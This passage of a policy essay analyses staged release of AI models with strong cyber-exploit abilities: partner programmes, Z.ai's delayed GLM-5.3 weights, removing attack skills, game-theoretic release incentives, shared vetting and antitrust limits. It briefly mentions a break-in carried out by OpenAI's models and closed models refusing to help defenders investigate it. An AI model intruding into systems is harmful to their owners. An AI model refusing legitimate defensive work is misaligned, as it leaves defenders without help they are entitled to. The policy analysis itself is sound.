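A smaller developer would find such a programme harder to fund. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic committed almost as much, up to $100 million, to Glasswing credits alone. Credits cost a developer less than their face value because it pays only for the computing, but a small lab has little computing to spare. Delaying a release could also reduce sales. If Z.ai sold nothing for two months, it would lose $17.5 million in revenue at its 2025 rate.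 The loss would be smaller if customers kept using its older models, and larger if they left for good.

A lab could run a cheaper programme by sending organisations scan results without letting them use the model directly, as Anthropic began to do in August. It would have fewer users to vet, but would still need people to check the findings and confirm that each organisation owned the code.

Small labs may also build dangerous models. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training its predecessor, GLM-5.2, further, without building a new base model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but that its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. A lab that tests only its new base models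 could miss a change like this.

### Delaying the weights

Until it publishes the weights, an open-weight developer has as much control over its model as a closed lab. It can host the model for partners, give them time to repair software, and then release the weights. Z.ai tried a short version of this in August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would give selected launch partners access first and hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it finished security tests and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

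Z.ai also did some defensive work. By its count, GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. As with Glasswing, the number of flaws found is a poor guide to the number repaired.

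A two-week delay is too short for most repairs. In the earlier hypothetical example of a single flaw, the patch came out on day 30 and the last users installed it on day 60. With a 14-day delay, an attacker who needed 10 days to prepare would be ready on day 24, six days before the patch. A 50-day delay would protect everyone, because the attacker would not be ready until day 60.

The delay also covered only the weights. Customers could already use a hosted version, since the DeepLearning.AI article lists subscriptions from $18 a month and paid access for software developers during the same period. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users, much as Anthropic divided Fable 5 from Mythos 5, but acknowledged that it would lose this control once the weights were public. An open-weight developer therefore needs a longer delay for the same protection, because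 it releases all of the model's abilities at once, while a closed lab can follow its partner period with a filtered public version.

Closed programmes can give defenders some of the head start that an open-weight publisher would otherwise provide by delaying release. In the summer, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A two-week delay adds only 7% to 11% to the current gap, so it makes little difference to a defender who already has the best closed model. But it may be the only head start for defenders whom US companies haven't admitted to their programmes, probably including many Chinese software makers.

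Open models differ in how long a delay they need. In July the US and British institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks, and it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of them. The best closed models, with safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.3, which followed a month later, was much stronger on ExploitBench. A fixed delay for every open model would have held up Kimi K3 for little benefit and might still have been too short for GLM-5.3.

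Setting the delay after testing would make more sense, but the public assessments have come too late for that. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the weights came out. Its assessment of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues cite, also followed publication. A publisher that gave such testers the model at the start of its delay could use their results to decide when to end the delay.

Licences can restore a little control after publication. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the model's licence, which requires a company with revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months to pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. This could influence a large cloud provider, which has a reputation and assets to lose, but it won't stop a criminal who runs the model on private machines.

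#### Removing the skill instead

Other Chinese developers have tried to make their models worse at cyberattacks. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max on material useful for finding and repairing flaws and left out material meant to improve attacks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. Alibaba also kept the model's weights private and promised to release smaller open versions later (Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*).

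If leaving attack material out of training works, a developer has less need for a partner programme, because the public model gives attackers less help. But attack and repair skills overlap, so removing one may weaken the other, and anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving out attack material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

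Outsiders have little evidence against which to check such claims. In October the research firm SemiAnalysis found that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%), according to Kiến Thức. This may be changing, since Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba all described their safeguards in more recent announcements.

#### The politics of open weights

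Chinese policy could still push developers towards open release or away from it. In July President Xi Jinping urged people to "encourage open-source", but in the same speech he warned of AI's risks, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi paired openness with "security and controllability", and argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Models it considers "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. Depending on the final wording, the ban could stop Chinese developers from publishing dangerous weights, but also from giving a foreign hospital early access, much as the US order in June cut off Anthropic's partners abroad.

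Many US companies oppose a ban on open weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic did not sign. The best example supporting the companies' argument is Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after closed models refused to help. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

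Open weights help defenders whose requests closed models refuse, but they also help attackers. Giving defenders access first and releasing the weights later is a reasonable compromise if the delay is long enough for repairs.

### Two developers deciding whether to wait

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models. Each can wait while partners repair software, or release at once. In this invented example, a higher number is better for the developer and takes in sales, reputation and its own concern about attacks:

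| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A does better by waiting too (5 against 4). If B releases, A does better by releasing (2 against 1). So both waiting is stable, and so is both releasing, although everyone prefers the first. What A should do depends on *p*, the chance that B will wait:

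A's average payoff from waiting = 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

A's average payoff from releasing = 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

Waiting is better when *p* is above 50%. Here a credible announcement by B can be enough, since B has no reason to break its word.

Neither developer has reason to wait if going first is worth more. Suppose releasing alone wins so many customers that it is worth 6 instead of 4. A now does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both release and get 2 each, though they could have had 5 each by waiting. A promise to wait no longer helps, because each gains by breaking it.

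A shared rule can change this by making early release more expensive. A filtered public version can do it too. If the developer that waits can sell one in the meantime, it keeps some customers who would otherwise go to its rival. The table assumes a penalty of 2 in one case and in the other that 2 units of sales stay with the developer that waits:

| | Both wait | Release alone | Wait alone | Both release | Result |
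|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain from going first | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Depends on trust |
| Large gain | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Both release |
| Large gain, with a penalty on both | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Both wait |
| Large gain, with filtered versions on sale | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Both wait |

Anthropic may have been able to keep Mythos-class models restricted while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 because, from June, it could sell Fable 5, the filtered version. An open-weight developer can do the same by selling hosted access while it delays releasing the weights, as Z.ai did. In both cases, the protection depends on the filters working.

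Nobody has measured these payoffs, but the June shutdown of Fable 5 suggests that rivals can gain when a leading model is off the market. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the suspension as an opening for Chinese competitors. But the shutdown was sudden and involuntary, so it probably frightened customers more than a planned delay would.

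A rule that binds only one developer can be worse than no rule. If the penalty applies to A but not B, and going first is worth 6, B releases. A then waits, because waiting gives it 1 and releasing would give it 0 after the penalty. Without the rule, A would have released and got 2. A sensible rule would therefore let A release once another developer has published an equally capable model. US developers could reasonably demand this exception if the rule did not cover Chinese developers.

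The game also changes if the two developers expect to meet again, since they release new models every few months. Suppose both wait until one breaks the understanding, and then neither ever waits again. Breaking it gains 1 now (6 instead of 5) and loses 3 in every later round (2 instead of 5). If each round counts *d* times as much as the one before, waiting is worthwhile when:

3*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 0.25

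So the developers can keep waiting without any penalty if the next round matters at least a quarter as much as this one. A rich lab that expects to be in business for years should meet that condition easily, but a small lab that will run out of money unless its next model sells may not. Each developer must also be able to see what the other has released and to whom, which is harder when partner lists are secret.

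### What developers could agree on

With a shared threshold, developers would know when to start waiting. The threshold can't be a single score on a well-known public test, because Mythos Preview completed every task in one such test, CyBench, and Meserole reported that scores on many others were close to the maximum. The agreement would have to specify the tasks, tools and computing allowed. In AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the leading closed models on short tasks, but almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack.

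Developers could also agree on a minimum delay before release that ends early if an equally capable model becomes public. The right maximum delay depends on how fast each partner can repair its systems. Disclosure terms are easier to standardise, though Anthropic, Google's Project Zero and OpenAI still follow different ones. Developers could use one format for reporting stolen logins, leaks and attempted misuse.

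The choice of partners is harder to standardise. A model that is unusually good at finding flaws in browsers should go to different organisations from one good at attacking industrial equipment. Under a common rule, a small company could still lack reviewers, and each developer would still have to decide how much risk to take with its own model. US and Chinese developers are also unlikely to accept each other's judgment of who is trustworthy, however similar their forms are.

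#### One check for several programmes

Developers could share some vetting, because an organisation's legal identity, security controls and staff background checks are the same whichever model it wants to use. Each developer would still have to assess the organisation's planned use, which differs from model to model.

A shared check could keep out more attackers than separate checks. Suppose each developer wrongly admits a dishonest applicant 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. A dishonest applicant to five programmes then has a 41% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). If one check decides for all five, the chance is 10%. One capable model may be all an attacker needs, so the single check is safer here, although an attacker who passes it can use all five models. The difference would be smaller in practice, because good forged documents could fool several developers.

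If a developer finds that an approved organisation has misused its model, other developers need to know quickly. Developers would also have to settle who is responsible when one relies on another's mistaken approval. Sector bodies and security firms could take on some of this work. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes OpenAI's plan to reach smaller infrastructure operators through such intermediaries. The same intermediary could work with several developers.

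Sharing a file of the facts that every developer wants would save partners time. If each application takes 40 hours, 28 of them spent on those facts, five separate applications take 200 hours. With the shared file, they take 28 + (5 × 12) = 88 hours.

Large partners can handle several programmes. Cisco and CrowdStrike were launch partners in Glasswing and also built OpenAI's models into their products. But if a company's reviewers already have a queue of flaws to check, a second model's findings would mostly lengthen that queue, though the company could use the second model to check the first one's findings. A small utility would usually do better with one programme and more help with repairs.

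Google and Microsoft are partners in Glasswing and also build competing models, which creates a different difficulty. Meserole warned that distillation can give a rival a model's abilities without its safeguards. A partner agreement should therefore ban training on the model's output, and a shared approval should not remove that condition.

#### Competition law

Competition law allows developers to share much of this information, but makes it risky for them to agree on release dates. If two competitors agree to hold back products, customers have less to choose from and each company is protected from competition by the other. Prosecutors could see such an agreement as a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. US courts treat agreements that only restrict supply very harshly, but for many other kinds of cooperation they weigh benefits against harms. EU law can exempt an agreement whose benefits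 reach consumers, if the restriction is necessary for those benefits and leaves enough competition.

Developers face less legal risk when they share warnings about attacks. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing lists of rejected applicants is riskier, because if several leading developers agree to refuse the same company, it can complain that they have organised a boycott. It would be safer for developers to share the evidence and decide separately.

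Meserole told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what security information they may exchange under antitrust and export control law. They would probably need more than guidance to adopt a common delay. A law that set the delay would solve most of the problem, because developers would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other. It could also set the penalty that, in the game, is necessary to deter developers from going first when doing so is very profitable.

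### Existing agreements and rules

Developers already cooperate on testing and on sharing information about threats, but much less on partner access:

| | Who it covers | Testing and controls | Partner access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Research, guidance and shared warnings | No common programme |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | Four layers of controls and audits | Not covered |
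| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Legal duties for the most powerful models | Optional |

All the Forum's members have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in advanced models. In his testimony, Meserole described Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as the work of individual members, not of the Forum. The Forum could still be a good place to develop common thresholds or a standard application, since it has already done similar work on grading jailbreaks.

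The companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September agreed to build four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine reports:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

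They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could add partner access later. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. In the game, such a promise helps when the gain from going first is small, because it makes each company more confident that the others will wait, but it doesn't remove the temptation when the gain is large. Outside audits could help more over several rounds if they showed whether a company had kept its promise.

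The June US order is the main exception to this focus on testing, since it covers both government testing and the choice of early partners. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model under the resulting framework. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including with simulated attacks. These duties also apply to open-weight models. The Act doesn't require developers to give defenders early access, but its voluntary code of practice lists staged access among the possible safety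 measures, such as starting with vetted users or postponing publication of the weights. Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU have the same duties as American ones, although no Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or signed the accord.
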